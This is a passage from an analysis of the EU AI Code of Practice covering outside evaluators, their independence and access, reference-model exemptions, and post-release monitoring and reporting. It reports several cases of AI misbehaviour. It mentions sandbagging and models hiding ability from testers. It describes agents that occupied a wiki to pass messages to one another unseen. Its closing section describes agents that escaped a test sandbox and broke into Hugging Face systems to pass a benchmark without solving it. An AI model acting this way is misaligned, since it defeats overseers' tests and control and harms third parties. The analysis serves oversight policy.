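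A provider that uses this exception can still release its model, but it should need a wider safety margin. In the earlier cyber example, the most defensible calculation put the model at 58%, and the tier began at 60%. If the provider added three points because nobody outside the company had checked its elicitation, the result would be 61% and the below-tier conclusion would fail, whereas it would hold if the provider added one point. The Code gives no figure for this allowance, so the provider would have to defend its choice.

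### Can a cyber test stand in for a biology test?

Measure 7.4 only requires a provider to explain why it used no outside evaluators "if no independent external evaluator was involved". Read literally, the measure would let a provider hire an outside firm to test its model's hacking ability, rely on its own staff for biology, and submit its Model Report without explaining why nobody outside the company had tested biology.

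The duty to test still applies separately to each risk. Appendix 3.5 requires outside evaluations "with regards to the systemic risk", by evaluators with significant expertise in that risk. The appendix sets out how to do the evaluations that Measure 3.2 requires for every systemic risk the provider has identified. The exception for similarly safe models also applies one risk at a time. A provider therefore needs outside evaluations for each of the four specified risks and any others it has identified, unless an exception covers that risk. One organisation could evaluate several risks if it has the required expertise in each.

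The gap is therefore in what the provider must report, and other parts of the Code narrow it. If the provider looked for a biology evaluator and failed to appoint one, it must widen its margin, and Measure 7.2 requires it to give details of that margin. If it relied on a comparison with an earlier model, Measure 7.3 requires it to justify the comparison. A provider that never looked would have neither explanation, and its report must also describe the access and resources it gave to outside evaluators, so an official could see that none of them worked on biology.

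A provider could object that the Code uses the phrase "with regard to a systemic risk" elsewhere but not in Measure 7.4. But Samwald and colleagues also ask readers to interpret the Code by its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The European Commission's study of Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk within a company, also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a rule of EU law should have practical effect. If officials read Measure 7.4 in the same way, "no evaluator" would mean "no evaluator for this risk". Otherwise, a single outside test of manipulation would excuse a provider from explaining the lack of outside tests for three other risks. A provider can avoid the argument by adding a paragraph on each risk.

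### Who is qualified?

Outside evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. If they will see commercially confidential information, they must also agree to protect it.

An evaluator that meets one of these conditions may not meet the others. A university virology group may know more about dangerous pathogens than any AI company, but may never have tested a language model or protected a secret that foreign governments want. An AI testing firm may have good security but no virologists. The two could work together, but both would then have to convince the provider that they can keep its information safe.

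Outside evaluators need the same kind of expertise as internal testers, but the provider may rely on an evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff. The provider must explain in the Model Report how the evaluator it chose meets the qualification criteria, and saying only that the evaluator is well known would not be enough.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an online workshop on 15 July 2026 at which the AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The experts responded positively overall but raised concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office published its replies on 21 October, describing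 them as its current views, which may change as the field develops. A provider could use such scores to show that it had chosen a suitable evaluator, but they would not replace the Code's own conditions.

### Can a paid evaluator be independent?

Under the Code's glossary, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the provider's control when it reaches its conclusions, with the help of contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

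A fee from a provider does not necessarily make an evaluator dependent on it. An evaluator with a yearly income of €5 million could survive losing a contract worth €100,000 a year, but would probably have to close or shrink if the contract were worth €4 million a year. The glossary's mention of contractual safeguards also implies that providers and evaluators will have contracts. The AI Office seems to agree, because the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop asks what standards evaluators should meet "when engaged by GPAI model providers".

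The difficult cases lie between 2% and 80%, and the Code sets no limit. The European Commission writes that evaluators should be free from the provider's financial "influence", which is stricter than freedom from dependence. An evaluator that earns a tenth of its income from one provider could survive losing that income but still be reluctant to upset the provider. The provider can also choose a different evaluator for its next model, so an evaluator that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

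According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that American evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they test, which can create a conflict of interest. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators.

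An evaluator can depend on a provider for access as well as money. It may need the provider's goodwill to get early access to models, and may have built its reputation on that access. All evaluators need some cooperation from the provider to test an unreleased model, so the Code's ban on operational dependence can't forbid all cooperation. It more plausibly forbids arrangements such as borrowing the provider's staff to run the tests, or letting the provider decide which results to keep.

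A provider could make its evaluator more independent by paying the full fee in advance, whatever the result. The contract could also let the evaluator choose its own tests and report its conclusions without the provider's approval. A government body could test the model without a fee, although it would have its own interests, especially if the provider were an important national company. The Code doesn't specifically require any of these arrangements, but each would help a provider show that it didn't control the evaluator.

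### Access, information and time

Appendix 3.5 requires the provider to give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, on the same terms as internal testers. Where appropriate, this includes access to a version of the model with few or no safeguards. Even an expert, independent evaluator can learn little from testing only the version that customers will use, because refusals can hide what the model can do.

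Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, tried to make "appropriate" more precise. They propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3), which they match to the three standards in the Code's definition of the word:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
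| AL1 | Send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3 | See all internal activity and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results | More innovative |

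The AI Office has no duty to follow this proposal by researchers. If it adopted the proposal, AL1 would rarely be enough for a below-tier conclusion. The Code requires elicitation, including by outside evaluators, to be at least state of the art, and Charnock and colleagues place the state of the art at AL2.

There is also a case for AL3. Charnock and colleagues suggest it when a decision to release a model depends on the evaluation, as it does when the model is close to a tier. The Code mentions access to activations and gradients, which are internal data that belong to AL3. And an evaluator that cannot retrain the model can't use fine-tuning to counter sandbagging.

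It also helps evaluators to know how the company ran its own tests, because they can then look for what it missed instead of repeating its work. They can also check whether the company tested a retrained version of the model or only the ordinary one. Without this information, they may spend most of their time on software problems that the company's staff solved months ago.

Outside evaluators have often had little time to test models. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Both periods are far shorter than the 20 business days the Code gives as an example, and they leave little time to investigate a surprising result.

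Companies have reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. A malicious evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a real cyberattack. Internal data can reveal a model's size and design, and an organisation that tests several companies' models might carry knowledge from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably control these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, separation of duties and secure rooms for reading documents. Evaluators can also study some of a model's internal activity through an interface, without holding a copy of its parameters.

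The Code allows some of these precautions. Providers may consider security when deciding how much access is adequate, and may run background checks on outside evaluators who could access unreleased parameters. But a provider that refuses access on security grounds should expect to be asked why a safer form of access would not have worked.

The Code also prohibits providers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission. Otherwise, a provider could train its next model on the test questions.

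### What the outside tests add to the Model Report

Under Measure 7.4, the provider must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, or links to them. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. The provider doesn't endorse a report by including it, so it can include a critical report and explain why it disagrees.

This duty has two weaknesses. It covers only "available" reports, and nothing in Appendix 3.5 requires an evaluator to write one. It is also subject to existing confidentiality obligations, which could include a contract that the provider drafted. If an evaluator found that a model can help someone make a nerve agent, but the evaluator's contract barred it from sharing its report outside the company, the provider might argue that it can't attach the report.

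The provider would still have to disclose the finding, because its duty to report all relevant results makes no exception for outside evaluations. But officials could lose the evaluator's own account of the result, including any doubts about the access it received.

As a partial remedy, Samwald and colleagues allow the provider to have the evaluators send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office when the provider submits the Model Report, instead of describing these itself. This would help if the two sides disagreed. For example, the provider might describe five days with the model as sufficient, while the evaluators might explain that they lost three of those days to software faults. But the provider decides whether to use this option, and is less likely to do so if it expects criticism.

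The provider also needs to plan for sample transcripts, because it must attach some to the Model Report but can't store an outside evaluator's test data without permission. The simplest solution is a contract that lets the provider keep only a few random samples.

### Are there enough evaluators?

More than 70 organisations took part in the AI Office's workshop for evaluators in December 2024, according to the European Commission. The AI Office selected 20 for the July 2026 workshop. Neither figure shows how many evaluators are qualified, because an organisation can attend a workshop without being able to test a frontier model, and the AI Office chose the 20 partly for the quality of their ideas about AI governance.

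If five providers each released four models a year that needed outside evaluation for all four specified risks, there would be 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 evaluations a year. If each evaluation took one team four weeks, and a team worked 46 weeks a year, roughly seven teams could do them all.

In practice the number would have to be much higher, because companies often release models at about the same time and an idle cyber team can't take over a biology evaluation. Shortages are therefore likely to affect evaluations of some risks more than others. Manipulation is a plausible example, because there is little agreement on how to measure it. Nuclear weapons are another, because many of the relevant experts work for governments and can't discuss what they know.

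Demand for independent evaluators is also growing outside the EU. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's governor signed laws in September 2026 to set standards for organisations that verify AI systems and to create a registry of evaluators. Nearly 30 countries have supported a statement calling for independent evaluations. The growing demand may eventually draw more people into the field, but in the meantime the same organisations may have to serve several governments and companies at once.

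Providers would be partly responsible for some shortages of evaluators. If companies announce launches late and offer evaluators a few days' work at short notice, few organisations will be able to keep a team of virologists on standby. Longer contracts would make it easier to hire staff but would also make evaluators more dependent on the companies that pay them. Small and medium-sized providers can ask the AI Office for support or resources.

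The AI Office is considering a more demanding form of outside testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop concerns embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. It raises questions such as who should grade the evaluators and when a company may delay publication of their findings. It also suggests rotating individual evaluators and making them wait before they take a job at the company, since people who work alongside a company's staff for months may lose some of their independence.

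The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations but doesn't require embedded evaluation. If researchers and officials came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risks, providers could face higher expectations without a change to the Code.

### Does the AI Act allow the Code to require this?

The Code changed repeatedly between its first draft in November 2024 and its final version in July 2025. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) records 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. The third draft, from March 2025, contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, including one on outside assessment with separate measures for the periods before and after release.

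*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that these measures went beyond the AI Act, arguing that recital 114 explicitly lets providers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. It also argued that compulsory outside testing would use up limited resources without clearly improving safety, because the science of evaluation was young, there were few expert assessors, and there was no settled way to tell whether an outside test was valid.

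The paper proposed that the Code encourage rather than require outside assessment before release, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked enough expertise of its own, and the provider could find qualified assessors.

The final text makes outside testing the default, with exceptions close to two of these conditions. A provider needs no outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe or safer, or if it searches properly but can't appoint any. The paper's proposal would have exempted a company with an excellent biology team from outside biology testing. The Code has no such exemption, presumably because a skilled team can still share its employer's blind spots and its interest in a timely launch.

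The final Code also has ten commitments, down from 16, and the rule on outside testing before release is now in Appendix 3. The rule is still mandatory because Measure 3.2 requires providers to evaluate their models as that appendix specifies. The change of wording may matter more than the move. The position paper describes the draft as requiring outside "assessment", whereas the final text requires outside "model evaluations", so evaluators only have to test the model, not review the rest of the provider's risk assessment.

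The objection from recital 114 has some merit. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. The European Commission calls them "a key element" in assessing and mitigating those risks and cites Article 55(1)(b), but the detailed requirement comes from the Code. A provider that hasn't signed the Code could reasonably argue that thorough internal testing is enough, and the Commission would have to judge whether it was.

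The argument is much weaker for signatories. Even on the position paper's reading, the Act allows internal or external testing "as appropriate", which does not leave the choice entirely to the provider. The Code can help determine when internal testing alone is inappropriate. A company can also decline to sign if it prefers to show compliance another way. A signatory that ignored Appendix 3.5 would not automatically have broken the Act, but it would have departed from the method it chose for showing compliance.

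### How much can an outside test prove?

Outside testing is most useful when it contradicts the provider's findings. If the provider's staff couldn't get a model to break into a realistic network but an outside team could, the below-tier conclusion may be false, whatever the internal score was. If the outside team also fails, the conclusion becomes more credible, especially if the two teams took very different approaches.

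Suppose the provider's team and an outside team each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability that the model has. If their mistakes were independent, the chance that both would miss it would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. But some mistakes have a shared cause. Suppose 10 of the 30 percentage points come from cases where the model hides its ability from any tester. The chance that both teams miss it is then about 14%. Outside testing still roughly halves the risk of missing the ability, but a provider that claimed 9% would be too confident.

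Two teams that use the same benchmark, software and prompts will share even more of their mistakes. An outside team that only reruns the company's test can confirm only whether the company ran it correctly. That can be worthwhile, because companies do make mistakes in running tests, but it provides little evidence of what stronger elicitation would find. For a below-tier conclusion, outside evaluators add more by building their own tests or trying methods the company left out.

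Outside evaluators also lack the provider's incentive to stop testing when a score is reassuringly low, and finding an ability the provider missed may improve their reputation. They lose this advantage if they depend on the provider for their income or if their contract lasts only three days.

Even a long, independent evaluation can't prove that a model lacks an ability. Appendix 3.5 also doesn't require the evaluators to judge whether the provider set its tier in the right place, left a large enough margin or was right to accept the remaining risk. A provider that writes "outside experts confirmed that the model is safe" may be claiming far more than those experts found. For example, the evaluators might agree that the model scored 41% on a hacking test and still think that a tier starting at 60% is too high.

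## When can comparison with an earlier model replace outside testing?

A provider can skip outside testing for a risk if its new model poses no more of that risk than an earlier model whose risk counts as acceptable. Appendix 2 of the Code calls the earlier model a safe reference model and the new one a similarly safe or safer model. The provider makes the comparison itself, and the Code doesn't require the AI Office to approve it first.

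The status applies to one risk at a time, so if a new model is worse than its predecessor at hacking but better at biology, the provider may be able to skip outside testing for cyber risk but not for biology.

### Choosing the reference model

Samwald and colleagues set three conditions for a safe reference model. The first is that the model was on the market before the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025 or has been through the full risk assessment. If it qualifies through the assessment, the provider must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.

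The provider must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a provider has this visibility into its own models, and into another company's model if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the parameters. Access to a rival's chatbot would not meet that condition. Downloading a model's parameters might not be enough either, because a full assessment may also require details of how the developer trained the model.

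Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. METR's sample Framework limits these grounds to evidence from monitoring and incident reports. The Code has no such limit, so a university experiment that revealed a serious danger would also count.

### Comparing the two models

The new model must then meet three conditions of its own.

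The provider must carry out risk identification for the new model and foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. If the reference model could only answer questions about biology but the new one can operate laboratory equipment, the comparison probably fails, even if both models score the same on tests.

The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", within a negligible margin of error. The Code doesn't define "light-weight", but the term presumably covers cheap, mostly automated tests such as sets of questions. The provider may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

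**The provider must know of no difference between the models that materially increases the risk.** For example, if people can download the new model but not the earlier one, they can strip out the new model's safeguards, which can make it riskier even if both models have identical scores. The provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the new model is materially riskier.

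The benchmarks may be light-weight, but the provider must run them under Measure 3.2, with the usual standards for elicitation and rigour, so its quick checks between full assessments don't normally count. The provider also needs to test both models under equivalent conditions, because using better settings only for the reference model could make a stronger new model look weaker.

The provider must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. Suppose both models score 40% on a hacking test, and each score has an independent error of 5 points either way. The error in the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the new model could be about 7 points better despite the equal scores. The provider would have to show that such a gap wouldn't materially increase the risk, or run a larger test.

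Two models with the same test score may also differ in ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its Framework, treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Better tools may improve one model much more than another with the same lower bound.

A test that is too easy makes the comparison meaningless, because no later model can beat a perfect score such as Astra's on ExploitBench. The requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should stop a provider from relying on such a test alone. For harmful manipulation, there may be no suitable benchmark at all. A provider could then truthfully say that its new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, without having run any. The Code rules this out by requiring the provider to have run such benchmarks, which implies that at least one must exist.

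For these comparisons, "model" means a single version, so a comparison of two chat versions doesn't cover an agent version.

### What the status excuses

The Code attaches five exemptions to the status:

| Duty | When the provider is exempt |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | For each risk on which the new model is similarly safe or safer |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | For each risk on which the new model is similarly safe or safer |
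| Updating the Model Report every six months | If the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk |
| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publishing a summary of the Framework | If all the provider's models are similarly safe or safer |

The rule on Model Report summaries doesn't specify whether the model must qualify for every risk or just one. A provider could argue that one is enough because the rule on six-monthly updates explicitly mentions every risk and this one doesn't. But if officials interpret the rule by its purpose, the model should have to qualify for every identified risk.

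When a provider claims all the exemptions, researchers are less likely to discover an error in its comparison. Without the exemptions, outside evaluators would test the model before release, and others could later study its strongest version, its written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The provider can instead withhold that access and publish no summary, though researchers could still test the ordinary product.

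The provider still has to complete the rest of the assessment, including its own evaluations and a below-tier conclusion for each specified risk. It must write a Model Report that justifies both the choice of reference model and the comparison. If something later undermines its reasons for accepting the risks, it must update the report without waiting for a six-month deadline.

METR's sample applies the exemption more broadly, letting the developer run lighter evaluations and simplify its reporting for risks on which the new model qualifies. The Code doesn't list either among its exemptions, although Appendix 2 refers to "reductions" in a provider's duties, and the principle of proportionality also favors the broader reading. A provider relying on last year's laboratory trial instead of running a new one would still have to explain why the old results apply to the new model.

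### References without a Model Report

A model released before 10 July 2025 can be a safe reference model even if its provider never wrote a Model Report or decided whether its risks were acceptable. The only check on its safety is that nobody may have reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, and this condition is easier to meet if nobody has assessed them.

These models include OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Code's chairs named all three among the most advanced models on the EU market, in a statement that Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Anthropic's precautionary decision about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons doesn't rule that model out for comparison, because its safeguards may keep the risk acceptable. But a new model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards would fail the comparison.

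More than a year of public use is plausibly a better test for common kinds of misuse than a few weeks with an outside evaluator, which could be an argument for the rule. That argument is much less convincing for rare disasters, because a model that creates a 5% chance of a catastrophe each year has a 95% chance of getting through its first year without one.

This weakness should matter less as models improve. A leading model of late 2026 will usually outscore one from early 2025 on hacking or biology, so its provider can't use the older model as a reference for those risks. The rule mainly helps with smaller and cheaper models. Providers that use it must still justify why the new model's own risks are acceptable, and it isn't enough to show that the older model never caused a disaster.

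### Can small increases add up?

Suppose a reference model scores 40% on a hacking test and each of its five successors scores two points more than the one before. If the provider compares each model only with its immediate predecessor, it can call every increase minor, even though the fifth successor scores 50%, ten points above the reference model.

The Code doesn't expressly forbid a provider from skipping outside testing by comparing a model with an earlier one that also skipped it. Whether this is allowed depends on whether the earlier model can be a reference model, which must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process".

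The better reading is that a model exempted from outside testing cannot serve as the reference model for another exemption. If an exemption ends, Appendix 2 requires the provider to complete the "previously exempted" parts of the full process, which suggests that the process was incomplete while the exemption lasted. This reading also fits the Code's purpose, because it prevents one outside evaluation from supporting an endless series of models. An official who adopted it would make the provider compare every successor with the original model, which would make the growing differences between them obvious. A provider could respond that it had followed the process correctly, because the rule on outside testing includes an exception for similarly safe models.

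Even if the Code permits chains, other rules limit them. The provider can't disregard an increase that materially raises the risk, however few points it involves. The margin for measurement error applies to every comparison. Each model also needs its own below-tier conclusion, with the general safety margin. In the earlier cyber example, the most defensible calculation added about 17 points to the model's score:

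| Model | Score | Above the original | Score plus 17 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reference | 40% | – | 57% |
| First successor | 42% | 2 points | 59% |
| Second successor | 44% | 4 points | 61% |
| Third successor | 46% | 6 points | 63% |
| Fourth successor | 48% | 8 points | 65% |
| Fifth successor | 50% | 10 points | 67% |

If the tier begins at 60%, the below-tier conclusion stops being true at the second successor, even if the provider calls the increases minor. If the tier begins at 70%, all five models fall below it, and outside evaluators may not have tested any of them. The original may also have had no outside test if it was released before July 2025.

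A model therefore can't reach a higher tier unnoticed through this chain of comparisons, as long as the provider's own scores are accurate. But outside evaluators check those scores, and without them the same error could pass from one model to the next. If the provider's software had always understated hacking ability by 15 points, all six scores would be too low by that amount, and the comparisons would still look consistent.

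The AI Office could detect a chain of comparisons from the Model Reports, since each one must justify the provider's choice of reference model. It could then ask the provider to compare the newest model directly with the first model in the chain. A provider could avoid a dispute by promising in its Framework to make that comparison for every new model.

### If the reference model loses its status

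A reference model can lose its status, for example if researchers discover that it gives far more help with chemical weapons than its developer thought. The provider then has six months to find another safe reference model for any newer model that relied on the comparison, or to complete everything it had skipped, including outside evaluation.

If the reference model lost its status on 1 March, the newer model could stay on the market without outside testing until 1 September. Six months is generous for a single model, since a public call and an outside evaluation could take about eight weeks. That period is more reasonable if several models relied on the same reference model and all need testing at once.

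The six months apply only to the duties the provider had skipped, and don't allow the provider to keep offering a dangerous model. Because the provider had argued that the two models were alike, a danger in the older one is a good reason to suspect the newer one too. If the newer model's risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the provider to restrict or withdraw it as necessary, and add safeguards.

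A chain of comparisons could delay testing of later models. Suppose a provider justified model C by comparing it with model B, and model B by comparing it with model A. If A lost its status as a reference model, the provider might take six months to test B, discover a problem, and then claim another six months to test C. The Code doesn't clearly rule this out, which is another reason to compare every model with one that has completed the full assessment.

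### Why have the exemption?

The best argument for the exemption is that repeatedly testing similar models wastes time that evaluators could spend on more dangerous ones. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (Anthropic's names for its large, medium and small models) at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of the work will go into Opus. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, calls the exemption clause "pretty broad ranging".

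The company can use Opus as a reference model only after it has completed Opus's assessment and the AI Office has received Opus's Model Report. If the company used the 15-business-day extension and sent only an interim report on launch day, it probably couldn't use Opus to exempt Haiku from outside testing that same day.

If half the models in the earlier estimate of 80 outside evaluations a year qualified for the exemption on every risk, the number would fall to 40. The exemption also suits minor updates. A provider that improves a model's Portuguese shouldn't need a new evaluation by outside virologists, provided that the update hasn't also improved the model's biology skills.

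The exemption may also help if the law starts to cover many models that are no longer near the frontier. According to the Future of Life Institute, the chairs wrote that they had drafted the Code for about 5 to 15 providers, but that the Act's compute threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. The exemption would reduce the work on some of these models while keeping them under the Code.

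The exemption is less useful to a small company releasing its first model, because the company has no earlier model of its own and would need detailed knowledge of another provider's. It is most useful to established providers with several models, which can usually afford outside testing anyway.

No signatory is publicly known to have used the exemption. The risk assessment section of OpenAI's Framework summary describes a set of evaluations for every model it covers and doesn't mention reference models. But the lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody uses the exemption, because providers justify their comparisons in confidential Model Reports and may not have to publish a summary of them.

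## What can overturn a below-tier conclusion after release?

A Model Report describes a model as it was when the provider tested it. After release, the provider may train the model further or connect it to new tools, users may find unexpected uses for it, and researchers may develop better tests. Any of these can show that the model is above the tier, or weaken the case for accepting its risk even if the model is still below it. The Code requires the provider to state in advance what would invalidate its argument, watch for signs of it, and update the report when the argument no longer holds.

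### Naming the conditions in advance

The Code requires risk tiers to be measurable but doesn't expressly require the same of the failure conditions that a provider lists under Measure 7.2. However, Measure 7.6 gives the provider a reason to update the report when a listed condition occurs, and the provider can't apply that rule if the condition is too vague to tell whether it has occurred.

The invented report on biological weapons named two conditions that could overturn its conclusion. The first was the model gaining access to specialised biological design tools, which the company can check at least for its own products. The second was a laboratory study finding a "much larger" effect than the planning study did. The company and an official could argue for months about whether a result was "much larger". The company could instead use a figure of 1.8 for the top of the confidence interval,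 since it already planned to apply the tier's safeguards at that point.

Other vague conditions can be sharpened in the same way:

| Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|
| The model becomes significantly more capable | Any version on the market scores above 47% on the same hacking tasks |
| A laboratory study finds a much larger effect | The top of the study's 95% confidence interval is 1.8 or higher |
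| New jailbreaks appear | A published technique gets more than 15% of a fixed set of forbidden requests past the safeguards |
| Criminals misuse the model | The provider confirms that a user exploited a previously unknown software flaw with the model's help |

The 47% comes from the earlier cyber example, in which the model scored 41% and the provider allowed up to 6 points for gains over six months. A score above 47% would show that this allowance was too small, but not that the model had reached the tier at 60%. The provider might be able to restore its conclusion with a larger test.

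A provider has some reason to prefer vague conditions, because a specific one can force it to reassess a model at an inconvenient time. But a specific condition also gives the provider some protection, because if the model's score rises to 44%, it can point to a limit it set before it knew the result.

### What triggers an updated report

The provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

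- One of the conditions the provider listed has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or available resources have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation while it works.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into products, has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
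- New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate, such as much better evaluation methods or evidence that the old tests were a poor guide to the real world.

The last example can apply even if the model hasn't changed. If a university team published software that raised several models' hacking scores by 25 points, a provider that had allowed 9 points for better elicitation would have to reconsider its conclusion.

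A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, so the provider can't wait for someone to get hurt. The Code's wording suggests that even a trivial near miss counts under Measure 7.6. Measure 1.3, which governs reviews of the Framework, counts incidents and near misses only if they probably indicate that a risk is unacceptable, but Measure 7.6 has no such qualification.

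The provider must finish an update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for it. But if a deliberate change requires an update, the provider must complete both the update and a new full assessment before it offers the changed model. OpenAI added always-on agents to GPT-6 Astra 26 days after release. This change could fall under the stricter rule, since the Code counts versions with different tools as versions of the same model. OpenAI would not have needed an update if its original assessment had already covered such agents.

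The provider must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally, though the 15-business-day extension is also available for updates. The update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why.

### Updates every six months

Even if nothing has gone wrong, the provider must send an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. This update isn't required if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available resources haven't changed, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

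The exception for an upcoming release could matter a lot to companies that release models often. Suppose a provider submits its report on a new model on 1 January and releases a stronger model on 20 July. An update to the older model's report would be due on 1 July, but the provider can skip it because the stronger model is less than a month away. After 20 July, the older model may no longer be among the provider's most capable. Its report might therefore never get a routine update, although customers could keep using the model for years. The provider would still have to update the report if one of the other triggers occurred.

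### Watching the model in use

Measure 3.5 requires the provider to monitor a model, from its release until its withdrawal from the market, for evidence that a risk may have become unacceptable or that the Model Report needs an update. The provider must consider a list of example methods, including rewards for people who report flaws, searches of malware and public forums, and privacy-preserving analysis of inputs and outputs. If the provider runs its own products on the model, it must monitor the model there too. A provider that lets people download its model can't see most of what they do with it, so it has to rely more on public sources.

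At the Signatory Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to use data from real-world use. CADE reports that such data can complement pre-release tests and help providers assess risk. The Code had required monitoring after release since its publication a year earlier, so the presentation is better understood as guidance on how to meet that duty. The German site Digital Magazin instead describes it as a shift from a single snapshot to continuous observation.

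Usage data can disprove a below-tier conclusion. If a customer's agent breaks into a well-defended network, the model can evidently help do so, whatever it scored in laboratory tests. A lack of bad cases is much weaker evidence in the other direction. If a provider examines a random million conversations and finds no successful help with a cyberattack, the true rate could still be as high as about three per million, at the usual 95% confidence level. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300 cases a day. The commercial version may also refuse requests that it could fulfil, so its record is better evidence of whether the safeguards work than of whether the model is below a tier.

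For each risk, the provider must give outside evaluators free access after release to the most capable version of the model on the market, that version's written reasoning where available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The provider must publish its criteria for choosing them, but the Code requires only an "adequate" number of evaluators.

These evaluators have protections that an evaluator working under contract before release might lack. The provider must not retaliate against them for testing the model or publishing their findings, as long as they meet conditions such as protecting user data and following the provider's disclosure procedure. It also normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. An evaluator who thinks a below-tier conclusion is wrong can therefore say so publicly.

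Monitoring can still fail. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how OpenAI agents occupied a dormant wiki for two months and made roughly 18,000 posts, partly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, discovered this. The time limit for updating a Model Report starts only when the provider becomes aware of a reason to update it, so a provider that monitors badly may keep an outdated report for longer.

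### Forecasting the next tier

Measure 1.1 requires the provider to forecast in its Framework, for every risk with tiers, when one of its models will first exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the provider must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Measure 3.5 requires the provider to use its best efforts to gather information for these forecasts.

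In the cyber example, the provider's best model is 19 points below the next tier. It would close that gap in about 23 months if scores rise by 10 points a year, or about 11 months if they rise by 20. The provider could report that range and explain why it considers one rate more likely.

Officials can also use the forecast to check the safety margin. A rise of 20 points a year is 10 points in six months, but the margin allows only 6 points for capability gains over that period. The provider might reply that most of the rise will come from new models, not from updates to the current one. That could be true, but the provider would have to explain the 4-point difference.

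Providers may also use aggregate forecasts and surveys produced with other companies, which the Signatory Taskforce discussed in March 2026. Combining forecasts can cancel out individual errors and makes it harder for one company to choose a conveniently distant date. But companies define their tiers differently, so they would first have to agree on a common event to predict, such as a model solving eight-hour hacking challenges half the time. Combining forecasts also would not remove errors that forecasters share, such as their overestimates of novices' success in the 2025 biology trial.

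### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used a previously unknown flaw in a software package server to get from its isolated test environment onto the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for a way to pass the benchmark without solving it. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions.

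*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI updated any Model Report afterwards, so what the Code would have required has to be worked out by analysis. The answer differs between the two models.

GPT-5.6 Sol was already public, so it should have had a Model Report if OpenAI offered it in the EU. The intrusion was a ground for updating that report, whether it counted as a serious incident or only a near miss. This applies even though the agents were running in a test and not for a customer, because the trigger covers any incident involving the model, and "model" can include versions that customers never see.

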